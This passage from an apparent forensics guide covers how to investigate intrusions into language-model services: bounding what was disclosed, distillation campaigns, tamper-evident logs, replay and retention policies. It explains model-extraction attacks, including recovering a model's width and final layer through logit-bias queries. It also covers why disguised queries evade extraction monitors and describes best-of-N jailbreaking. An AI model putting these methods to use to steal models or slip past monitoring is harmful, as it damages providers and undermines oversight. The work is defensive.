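The upper and lower bounds on exact copying can be nearly equal. If the defender has every answer and all the protected text, a search can find every shared run of ten or more tokens. The full list of matches is an upper bound on exact copying of that length. After the investigator removes coincidences and anything the intruder supplied, the matches that are left are a lower bound on what the intruder received. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from paraphrase, encoded text and facts that the intruder could infer.

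For retrieved documents, the defender can usually count the files that may or may not have been disclosed. Suppose the investigator finds recognisable text or facts from 40 of the bank's 300 retrieved loan files. The intruder received something from at least those 40, and the answers cannot have passed on text from more than 300. To narrow the range, the investigator can regenerate the answers without each of the other 260 files, as described earlier, and see which files affected the answers.

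A system prompt is in the context of every answer, so the intruder learned at least whatever the model repeated and at most the entire prompt. The prompt is often only a page or two long, so the defender can assume the intruder has all of it and change any passwords or codes it contains.

The gap between what the model could read and what it repeated is far wider for training data. An investigator might confidently identify 50 memorised passages in an intruder's log. The length of the answers limits how much other training text they could contain, but not which documents that text could have come from. A model like OLMo 2 32B has about 3.2 billion training documents, and the investigator usually cannot rule out any of them.

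## How much of the model itself was copied

An intruder can copy a model by working out some of its parameters, or by training another model to behave like it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) distinguish a *high-fidelity* copy, which gives almost the same output as the original on every input, from an *accurate* one, which only has to match the original's performance on certain tasks. A defender can use algebra to check for stolen parameters, but usually has to build a copy to measure copied behaviour.

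### Width and final layer from token probabilities

In its last step, a language model turns a list of $h$ internal numbers, the *hidden state* $g$, into a score for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix $W$ with $l$ rows and $h$ columns:

$$z=Wg.$$

The software then converts the scores into probabilities. The number $h$, the model's *hidden width*, is usually much smaller than the vocabulary size. LLaMA 65B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden width of 8,192.

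So every list of scores is a combination of the same $h$ columns. Suppose a tiny model has four tokens and a width of 2. One prompt gives the scores 1, 2, 3, 0 and another gives 3, 1, 4, 5. Any further prompt must give a combination of those two lists, such as their sum (4, 3, 7, 5). An attacker who never finds a third independent list can conclude that the width is 2.

For a real model, the attacker sends more than $h$ random prompts and counts the independent lists. Rounding errors make all the lists look slightly independent, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sudden drop in the *singular values*, which measure how much each additional direction contributes. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, they found the drop at 2,047.

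The same calculation also recovers the final layer $W$, but only as $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown $h\times h$ matrix. More queries cannot remove all of this uncertainty, because rotating the final layer doesn't change the model's answers if the rest of the model is rotated to match.

Commercial services did not return every score. OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let users add a *bias* to the scores of up to 300 tokens. When the API returned the top five, an attacker could add the same large bias to any five tokens to push them into the list. The differences between their log-probabilities equaled the differences between their original scores. Keeping one of the five tokens the same in every query gave the attacker four new scores each time, so a vocabulary of 100,000 took about 25,000 queries for each prompt. Finding only the model's width took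 fewer queries, because scores for slightly more than $h$ tokens were enough.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire final layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under \$20. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under \$200 and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than \$2,000. After they told the affected providers, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

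The final layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, it contains about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total. Earlier methods could copy small networks almost exactly, but Carlini and colleagues noted that none scaled to production language models.

An investigator can repeat the calculation if the log includes the biases the intruder set and the probabilities the service returned. Suppose the intruder collected scores for 500 prompts from a model with a width of 8,192. The intruder could learn from those scores only that the width is at least 500, and could not determine the whole final layer.

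### Gauges computed from queries and answers

Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, proposed a monitor that estimates how much of a model its users have extracted. They tested it on decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple questions, hosted by the service BigML. The monitor uses two measures, one based on information gain and the other on how much of the input space the queries cover.

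A defender can measure information gain by training a *surrogate*, a stand-in for the intruder's copy, on the logged queries and answers. Suppose a bank's model approves 500 of 1,000 test applications and refuses the rest, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about each decision. A surrogate trained on the intruder's first 50 queries sorts the applications into two equal groups, each 80% correct. The remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits per decision, so the gain is 0.28 bits. If the groups are 98% correct after 500 queries, the gain is 0.86 bits, and the surrogate reproduces most of the model's behaviour on these applications.

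Coverage takes less computation and works well for accounts that pool their answers. Suppose one branch of the tree handles applicants aged 18 to 38 with incomes from 20,000 to 60,000. One account's queries cover ages 20 to 30 and incomes from 30,000 to 50,000, which is half of each range, or 25% of the branch. A second account covers ages 28 to 38 and incomes from 40,000 to 60,000, also 25%. The smallest rectangle containing both sets of queries covers 67.5% of the branch.

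*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic et al., 2022) instead measures each account's privacy loss using PATE, a noisy vote among separately trained models. Queries that divide the models add more to this loss. When nearly all the models agree, one switching its vote has almost no effect on the result. But if 250 models split 130 to 120 between two labels, and the noise added to each count has a standard deviation of 40, the noise has a 43.0% chance of changing the winner. One model switching to the minority raises that chance to 44.4%, so the answer reveals much more about the data behind each vote.

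One system makes users solve a computational puzzle before they can read an answer, and the puzzles get harder as an account's privacy cost rises. Its designers found that the privacy cost reliably identified users who were trying to extract more than expected. But the service returns its ordinary predictions without noise, so the privacy cost is not a differential privacy guarantee and gives no upper bound on what an account's user learned.

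These gauges are harder to apply to a language model, because text has no simple axes like age and income. A defender can sort the prompts by task and estimate coverage for each task. An average over everything the model can do would hide a narrow campaign, such as millions of prompts only about coding.

### When extraction queries look ordinary

*MISLEADER* (2025) points out that most defences rely on extraction queries looking unusual. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) proves that, for models a small decision tree can represent, no defence based on watching queries can run in a reasonable time, let honest users query the model freely and also guarantee to stop extraction.

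The proof describes an attacker whose queries look like an honest user's. It relies on a problem called *learning parity with noise*. Suppose someone picks a secret string of 0s and 1s, then publishes many random strings, each with a bit showing whether it has an odd or even number of 1s in the positions where the secret has a 1. A fixed share of these bits, chosen at random, are wrong. Anyone could find the secret by solving equations if there were no errors, but the errors make every known method impractically slow when the secret is long. They also make the published data look like coin tosses. The attacker disguises the useful queries as data of this kind, so they look random to the defender, and uses the secret to decode the answers.

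The theorem assumes that the parity problem is this hard, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that honest queries are random enough for the attacker to imitate. It does not cover language models, defences that alter the answers, or evidence from outside the queries, such as who paid for an account.

The result still matters to an investigator who already knows that one account was hostile, because queries from other accounts working with it may look innocent. A surrogate trained on disguised queries may also learn much less than the attacker did, so a low score for the surrogate is not an upper bound on what the attacker learned.

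### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The campaigns that Anthropic described in 2026 relied more on false identities than on disguised queries. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its Claude models. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026) summarises a June letter to US senators in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes further campaigns by seven laboratories. The table lists the campaigns with available figures. In "agentic" work, the model carries out a task over many steps, often using other software.

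| Disclosed | Laboratory and period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given separately | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive answers |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given separately | Agentic coding, tool use |
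| June | Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Nearly 29 million | About 25,000 | Software engineering, reasoning |
| September | Alibaba, May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning, agentic tasks, software engineering |
| September | Moonshot, May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one proxy network | Reasoning |
| September | DeepSeek, 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Reasoning |
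| September | Zhipu, 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days | Reasoning, cybersecurity |
| September | Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Coding sessions, answers to users' conversations |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so adding the totals would count some exchanges twice. All the figures come from Anthropic. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September findings, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

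The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a laboratory copied. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, which could improve its models without training them to imitate Claude.

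Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, the model in the April incident. As with its other statements of this kind, how much this rules out depends on how Anthropic searched.

### Linking the accounts

An investigator examining these accounts one at a time could easily have missed the campaigns. The June figures average about 1,160 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which is normal for a busy user. Alibaba's traffic peaked sometime between May and July, when the average was about 860 a day.

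Anthropic linked the February accounts by comparing internet addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same groups on their platforms. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic compared the timing of the MiniMax campaign with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

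This evidence is outside Karchmer's theorem, but it can still mislead. Many laboratories reach Claude through *proxy services*, which resell access through large pools of accounts. One of these networks ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Grouping accounts by shared infrastructure could therefore attribute answers to one laboratory when they went to another.

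The opposite error is also possible. Proxy services often save their customers' conversations, and laboratories can buy these records, so a laboratory may hold answers that Claude gave to a user with no connection to the campaign. Some services also use API credentials stolen from real companies, so those companies' logs mix the thief's requests with legitimate ones.

It helps to measure disclosure twice, first with only the accounts that the evidence firmly links and then with every plausible account. Only the firmly linked accounts support a lower bound on what one laboratory received.

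### Training a student on the log

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported that new safeguards had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. According to a Chinese news report, 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic also found that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

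The difference is 43 of the test's 500 tasks. Chance variation would typically account for about 13, so the full reasoning probably helped, although a second training run could change the size of the gap. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes a similar result from OpenAI in November, in which student models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security than those trained on summaries.

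A defender can use the same method on an intruder's log:

1. Choose a starting model that the intruder could plausibly have had, and test it.
2. Train one copy on the logged exchanges, exactly as the intruder received them.
3. Train another copy on the same prompts, with answers from a freely available model.
4. Test both copies on tasks that are not in the log.

The first copy's improvement over the starting model shows how much the log helped this student. Any competent answers might have helped, so the first copy's lead over the second shows how much of the improvement depended on the protected model. Anthropic's two figures show how much the full reasoning added to the summaries, but without the starting model's score they don't show how much either student gained overall.

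The tests should cover more than the subjects in the log. According to Anthropic's September report, the company's own research found that distillation can help a student gain dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. General reasoning improves performance in many fields, so a student trained mainly on coding answers may get better at chemistry too.

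The defender must also count protected reasoning as disclosed to the intruder, even if the service sent it only in encrypted or otherwise unreadable form, because clients have later managed to read reasoning sent this way.

Training on the whole log may cost too much, but training on a random sample is enough to show that the exchanges were useful. Training student models on 1%, 10% and 50% of the log would also show whether the gains were levelling off. The amount of data alone is a poor measure of how much a student gains. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as counting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens extracted than before. Even after a tenfold reduction, a student could lose much less than 90% of its gain if the remaining data were well chosen.

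### Why the intruder may have gained more

A student's improvement is only a lower bound, because a better training method could extract more from the same log.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual practice of testing a student immediately after distillation. A real attacker would probably continue with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Some defences that seemed to work immediately after distillation failed after this further training. Simple attacks using data that current APIs readily provide also ended up improving the student's reasoning as much as attacks that extracted the full hidden reasoning.

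After a light round of reinforcement learning, OpenAI's students still did better with exact reasoning than with summaries. The results may differ because the students had different amounts of further training, or because the attacks could reconstruct more reasoning than a summary contains. A defender should therefore test the student before and after reinforcement learning.

How much a student model copies also depends on which examples it emphasises. *The Distillation Game* compares passive students with adaptive ones, which give more weight to the most useful examples. On two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, the adaptive students recovered substantially more of the teacher's ability, even against the best existing defences.

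An intruder may also have a stronger starting model, or answers from other companies' models to combine with the log. Zhipu took answers from another US laboratory's model and had Claude grade them. Those grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, and a student model trained only to imitate Claude's text would miss most of their value.

If the student does not improve, that is only weak evidence that the log was harmless, because the training may have gone badly. The token-count ceiling is little help with imitations. No current method gives a useful upper bound on how much behaviour an intruder could copy from a large log.

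### Does distillation explain rivals' progress?

A student model's improvement on a test does not show that distillation made a rival company competitive. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written in response to the February accusations, argues that distillation was probably not a crucial factor, and that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect at most on its next model.

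The campaigns by Moonshot and MiniMax were much larger. Interconnects estimates that they collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The open model Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens in the stage of training where a model learns from example answers. Interconnects accepts that the larger amount could meaningfully improve a model, but warns that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a model worse. How to use such answers well is a research problem.

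Its main argument concerns reinforcement learning, which the best models now need on a large scale. Most of the computing goes into generating the model's own attempts, which another model's answers cannot replace. A laboratory therefore still needs its own chips and engineers, however many answers it collects.

The September figures weaken the argument about volume. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were the same length, they would amount to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, although not all of them were training data. Javaheri and colleagues' results also suggest that reinforcement learning can make stolen answers more valuable. But the argument about computing cost still holds. Anthropic also has reasons to stress the importance of distillation, since it uses these campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports.

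Tracing the effect in a finished model is harder still. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes a developer who uses a commercial model's answers to train a small model that converts PDF files to text. The developer then uses the small model to produce a large collection of text and trains a new model on it from scratch. The commercial model has indirectly influenced the new one, even though the new model's training data may include none of the commercial model's answers.

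## What to log so that an incident can be reconstructed

The methods described so far work only if the service recorded the data they need, because nobody can recover an unlogged context after an intrusion. *Forensic readiness* means planning in advance what to record so that a later investigation can rely on it.

### Advice from digital forensics

*Forensic Readiness* (Tan, 2001) aims to make the evidence from an incident as useful as possible and the investigation as cheap as possible. Tan had judged a contest in which 13 participants analysed a compromised computer. The intruders had spent about two hours on it, and the participants took an average of 40 billable hours to work out the intruders' actions.

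Tan wrote that "what is not logged is lost". The paper recommends sending log entries to a separate central machine, because an intruder may be able to edit those on the compromised one. It also recommends synchronising clocks and confirming each finding with several independent records. But a language model service often has at most one record of what a prompt contained. A network log can confirm that an account connected at 14:05 and received six kilobytes, but it cannot confirm the text if the traffic was encrypted.

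In Robert Rowlingson's ten-step process for forensic readiness, published in 2004, an organisation first lists the situations in which it would need digital evidence, then finds out what evidence it already has and decides what else to collect. The later steps cover lawful collection, secure storage, monitoring, when to begin a formal investigation, staff training, documenting the case and legal review. An operator that keeps logs only for billing and debugging has skipped the early steps. Billing and debugging require token counts and error codes, but not the passages that the model read.

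In the *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Scarfone and Souppaya (2023) ask organisations to decide which events and details each system must record and which it must not. They deliberately leave the choice of fields to each organisation, and they ask reviewers whether the guide should address generative AI. NIST was still working through reviewers' comments in November 2025, according to its *Log Management* project page (2021), which it updates.

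NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) recommends that investigators establish the sequence of events and which assets each event involved. It also recommends keeping an inventory of data, with owners and locations, to help show what an incident may have exposed. The assets in an office network are mostly machines and files, but those in a language model service also include every passage that the software copied into a context. Many services do not record these passages.

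### The record a service needs

Working backwards from the methods in the earlier sections gives the following list.

| Field | Question it answers | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt and full context, in order | What could the model read, including earlier turns and saved notes? | The defender cannot rerun the answer or limit what it could have revealed |
| Retrieved documents, with version and passage | Which files could the answer have passed on? | The list of exposed files grows to everything the account could open |
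| System prompt version | Which instructions and secrets were in the context? | The defender must assume the most sensitive version in use at the time |
| Tool calls, with their full results | What reached the model from databases, mailboxes and web pages? | Nobody can audit the database queries |
| Model version, including fine-tuning | Which parameters produced the answer? | Tests for memorised text may use the wrong model |
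| Sampling settings and seed | How likely was this answer, and can the defender regenerate it? | Calculated probabilities may be wrong |
| Answer as sent, with its length and stopping point | What did the intruder receive? | Token counts may still give a ceiling, but there is no text to search |
| Token probabilities returned, and biases the user set | Could the intruder calculate parameters or test for training data? | The defender must assume the most the service could have returned |
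| Refusals and filter decisions, with the rule in force | What did each refusal reveal? | A leak may look like a successful defence |
| Any privacy noise, with its settings | How much of the privacy budget did each answer use? | There is no epsilon to add up |
| Credential, account, payment details and network address | Which exchanges came from the same intruder? | Cooperating accounts look separate, and legitimate queries get mixed in |
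| Time and sequence number | Which version of the data was current, and are any entries missing? | The defender may test the log against the wrong records |

The service should record the context immediately before the model runs, after the software has added the system prompt, documents and saved notes.

The log should record both the full reply the model generated and the part the intruder received. If a model writes 400 tokens and a filter stops the reply after the intruder has seen 250, an investigator who has only the model's output will overestimate what the intruder received, while one who has only an entry marked "blocked" may conclude that the intruder received nothing. Having both records also shows where the reply stopped, which may itself reveal something.

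At about four characters per token, a context of 20,000 tokens takes 80 kilobytes, so logging the full contexts of a million requests a day would produce 80 gigabytes daily. Much of this is repetition, so the service can store each version of a system prompt or document once and log only an identifier. Logging the 20 most likely tokens with their probabilities would add more than 120 bytes for each token of an answer, but a defender who has kept the model can recalculate them closely. In their place, the log needs only the number of probabilities returned and any biases the user set.

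A detailed log is also a target for attackers, because a log that copies every context will soon contain much of a bank's loan files and any passwords that customers pasted into their prompts. Scarfone and Souppaya warn that recording more is not necessarily better, and ask organisations to check whether a log might capture passwords, private keys or access tokens. Storing document identifiers instead of the text reduces the risk, as long as the document store has its own protection.

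### A chain of four entries

An intruder who gains control of the logging machine may try to rewrite the log. A *cryptographic hash function* makes this easier to detect. It turns data of any length into a short code, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same code. In a *hash chain*, the code for each entry $X_j$ also covers the previous code:

$$C_j=H(C_{j-1},X_j).$$

Suppose each entry $X_j$ records only the number of a loan file that the assistant read. Let the toy hash $C_j$ be the remainder when $31\,C_{j-1}+X_j$ is divided by 997, starting from $C_0=0$. Anyone could defeat this formula, but the chain works the same way with a real hash function. To hide that the assistant read file 873, the intruder changes the second entry from 873 to 205.

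| Entry | File read | Original code | Code recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 2 | 873, changed to 205 | 684 | 16 |
| 3 | 156 | 423 | 652 |
| 4 | 590 | 742 | 862 |

If the intruder changes only the file number, an investigator who recalculates the second code gets 16 instead of 684 and knows that somebody altered the entry or its code. But if the intruder also replaces the last three codes with 16, 652 and 862, the chain will be consistent. To detect this, the investigator needs a copy of the original final code, 742, from somewhere the intruder could not reach. The investigator would also need that copy to detect that the fourth entry had been deleted, because the remaining three still form a valid chain.

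### Keys that an intruder cannot run backwards

Keeping an outside copy of every new code requires a constant connection to another machine. Secret keys that change over time remove this need. In the 1990s, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined a goal they called *forward integrity*, which is that an intruder who takes over the machine cannot alter earlier entries undetected, even with every key stored on it at that time. In their approach, the machine replaces its key at the end of each time period and erases the old one.

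Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, change the key after every entry:

1. The logging machine starts with a secret key $A_1$, which a trusted machine also holds.
2. For each entry, it calculates the chain code $C_j$ and a tag $Z_j=\text{MAC}_{A_j}(C_j)$. A MAC, or message authentication code, is a tag that only someone with the key can calculate.
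3. It calculates the next key, $A_{j+1}=H(A_j)$, and permanently erases $A_j$.

An intruder who takes over after the fourth entry finds only $A_5$. To replace the last three codes with 16, 652 and 862, the intruder now needs new tags, which depend on $A_2$, $A_3$ and $A_4$. The intruder cannot calculate those keys from $A_5$, because a hash function cannot be reversed. The trusted machine can recalculate every key from $A_1$, and will find that the old tags do not match the new codes.

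The intruder can still delete the fourth entry but cannot write a valid replacement, so the log stops after the third. A properly closed log ends with a special final entry, and the intruder cannot forge one at an earlier position. However, if the intruder takes over the machine before it erases $A_4$, the fourth entry has no protection.

The method also encrypts each entry with a key that depends on $A_j$ and the type of entry. This prevents the intruder from reading earlier prompts in the log. It also lets the trusted machine give a reviewer the keys to only some types of entry, such as account names and times but not prompts. The chain covers the encrypted text, so the reviewer can check the whole log without reading all of it.

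Schneier and Kelsey point out that once intruders control a machine, it will log whatever they want, so no method can protect later entries. Cryptography can only detect deletion, and preventing it takes something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. If the machine always has a fast, secure and reliable connection to a trusted one, it can simply send each entry there at once. An operator with many servers can also have them record one another's latest codes, so that an intruder would have to alter several logs consistently.

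### Trees for long logs and dishonest operators

Changing the keys protects a log whose operator was honest until the break-in. It does not help if the operator wants to hide something, as a vendor might after an embarrassing breach. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the operator may be dishonest from the start.

They use a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs. For four entries with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, the tree is

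$$h_{12}=H(h_1,h_2),\qquad h_{34}=H(h_3,h_4),\qquad R=H(h_{12},h_{34}).$$

The operator signs and publishes the root $R$, which depends on every entry. To prove that the second entry recorded file 873, the operator supplies that entry with $h_1$ and $h_{34}$. The investigator hashes the entry, combines the hash with $h_1$ and then with $h_{34}$, and checks that the result is $R$. If the operator had changed the file number to 205, the result would not match $R$. Trillian, a widely used logging program, also stores its records in a Merkle tree (transparency.dev, *Verifiable data structures*).

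In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach needed about 3 kilobytes to prove that any one event was present, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to their proof. Their prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when another machine did the signing.

A dishonest operator might still keep two versions of the log and show one to the customer and the other to the investigator. To prevent this, customers pass the signed roots they receive to auditors, who demand proof that each new root covers everything the earlier ones did. At least one honest auditor must check regularly, because an operator who knew that nobody would check a particular root could tamper with the entries it covers without being caught.

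An investigator needs every relevant entry to put an upper bound on disclosure, and the tree can help prove that a list of entries is complete. Each branch can carry a summary of the entries below it, such as the set of account numbers. If the investigator asks for every entry from one account, the operator returns the matching entries and the summaries of the branches it skipped, which prove that those branches contain no entries from that account. The operator has to choose what to summarise before starting the log.

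### What an intact log can still miss

None of these methods can detect an event that the service never recorded. A hash chain over the Copilot audit log would have passed every check even though the file names were missing. The methods also cannot tell whether an entry was true when the service wrote it. Crosby and Wallach note that a malicious client could insert garbage, and someone using a stolen credential produces a correctly formed entry under the wrong person's name.

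Independent records can reveal some of these gaps. Suppose the billing system charged an account for 24 million output tokens, but the account's logged answers contain only 23.1 million. The log is missing the equivalent of about 900 answers of 1,000 tokens each, unless the two systems count tokens differently. When a machine logs much less than similar machines, Scarfone and Souppaya advise finding the cause, which could be a lack of storage, a human error or an intruder.

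### Replaying an answer

If the log lacks an answer but includes the full context, model version, sampling settings and seed, the defender can try to regenerate the answer. The *seed* is the number that determines the software's random choices, so the same seed and the same probabilities produce the same tokens.

In practice the probabilities may differ slightly, because computers round numbers as they add them. The order of addition can therefore change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ typically gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a *batch*, and the batch's size can change the order in which the software adds numbers, so the answer an intruder received can depend on how busy the server was.

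Most of these differences are too small to matter, but occasionally one changes which token the software picks, and every token after it may change as well. If this happens on average once in 1,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer has only about a 37% chance of being identical.

Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent a large open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. They then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition did not depend on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test with a smaller model.

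Few defenders can assume the service ran this way, but they need an exact replay mainly when the answer is lost. If the log has the answer, the defender can still calculate the probability of each of its tokens, as in the earlier tests that removed a document from the context. Small rounding differences barely affect those probabilities.

Replay can also test whether a logged answer is genuine. For each position, the defender gives the model the logged text up to that point and checks whether the seed produces the next logged token. An occasional mismatch is normal, but many mismatches suggest that somebody changed the answer or the wrong model was logged. Rinberg and colleagues' defence against parameter theft relies on this kind of check. In *DiFR*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) used a similar one to detect, within 300 tokens, a provider that had substituted a version of the model with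 less precise parameters.

This check can expose a false entry that a hash chain would accept, such as an answer that an intruder invented after taking over the logging machine. It would not expose an intruder who ran the real model on a harmless prompt and logged that exchange instead. Replay also cannot recover what a tool returned, because a web page or mailbox may have changed since.

### What cloud services record by default

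Many organisations use models through a cloud service, whose default settings may determine what they can later find out about an incident. In 2025, Amazon's Bedrock recorded by default which credential called which model, when and from what network address. It recorded prompts and answers only if the customer turned on a separate log. On Microsoft's Azure, customers had to turn on detailed request logs for OpenAI models, and even then the standard logs left out the text of prompts and answers. Google's Vertex AI logged requests and responses only if the customer turned this on.

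The generative AI conventions in OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, included fields for the model, sampling settings, seed and token counts. They recommended not recording system instructions, inputs and outputs by default, which may contain personal information.

With these defaults, an investigator may be able to show that an intruder used a model. If usage records separate the intruder's tokens from everyone else's, the investigator may also be able to calculate an upper limit on the information in the answers. But the investigator will have no text to search and no list of the documents the model read.

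This matters most when criminals steal cloud credentials and use the victim's account to run models or resell access to them. The security company Sysdig reported in 2024 that attackers had checked a victim's settings for logging prompts and answers. An intruder with enough permissions can also turn this logging off. Amazon's default account log records that change, so the defender can set an alert for it. Scarfone and Souppaya recommend monitoring whether logging is enabled and working normally. If the defender starts logging prompts and answers only after finding the intruder, the log will contain no earlier activity.

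## How long to keep logs and who holds them

Even a complete log helps only if it still exists when someone discovers the intrusion. An investigator wants every prompt, context and answer from the past few months. People whose prompts contain medical questions, loan files or source code often want the service to delete them immediately. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to keep personal data only for as long as its stated purpose requires. Investigating intrusions can be such a purpose, but the organisation has to justify the period it chooses.

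How long to keep logs depends on how long intrusions go unnoticed. Alibaba's first distillation campaign ran for 45 days. If the service deleted each entry after 30 days, a defender who discovered the campaign on its last day would have lost the first 15 days of entries. A 30-day log would have covered the whole Mythos incident when Bloomberg reported it on 21 April, but the first entries would have been deleted on 7 May. Defenders therefore have to suspend deletion as soon as they suspect an intrusion.

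### What the main providers keep

Under *zero data retention* (ZDR), the provider does not store prompts and answers after serving the request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises this to eligible API customers and adds that OpenAI staff cannot review the content. OpenAI still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review and reporting. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that people on OpenAI's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans do not get ZDR. For API customers without ZDR, the usual retention period in 2025 was up to 30 days at OpenAI and 55 days for Google's Gemini API.

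Anthropic's older arrangement, now called Legacy ZDR, has wider exceptions. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation, the company may keep the text for up to two years, according to *API and data retention*. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, programs that check conversations for signs of misuse.

Legacy ZDR does not cover some features. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days, data from its code-running tool for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. An investigator should find out which features the intruder used before accepting that no text survives.

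### Anthropic's change of course in 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, even for customers who had zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work, and checking requests one at a time cannot reveal the number of attempts.

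By default, no Anthropic employee could read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation for a reason such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular, and many regulated companies did refuse to use the models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* says they refused because the storage would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR. This is too strong as a general claim about the GDPR, which sets no fixed retention limit shorter than 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains the refusals more convincingly. It says a bank that let Anthropic store its data would have had to notify its customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal storage rules.

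OpenAI previewed a competing design, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Its automated systems look for misuse across related conversations and send OpenAI a narrow safety signal, but not the conversation text. Customers who want to combine it with ZDR must provide storage they control, according to OpenAI's API documentation.

Reports followed within days that Anthropic would also let customers hold the data. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, objected that this would only move the compulsory copy. For an investigator, the advantage of the design is that the copy would still exist.

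Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention (ZDR). If an intruder used one of those customers' credentials in that period, Anthropic may have no text from the intrusion unless its systems flagged it.

### Who can investigate under the new arrangement

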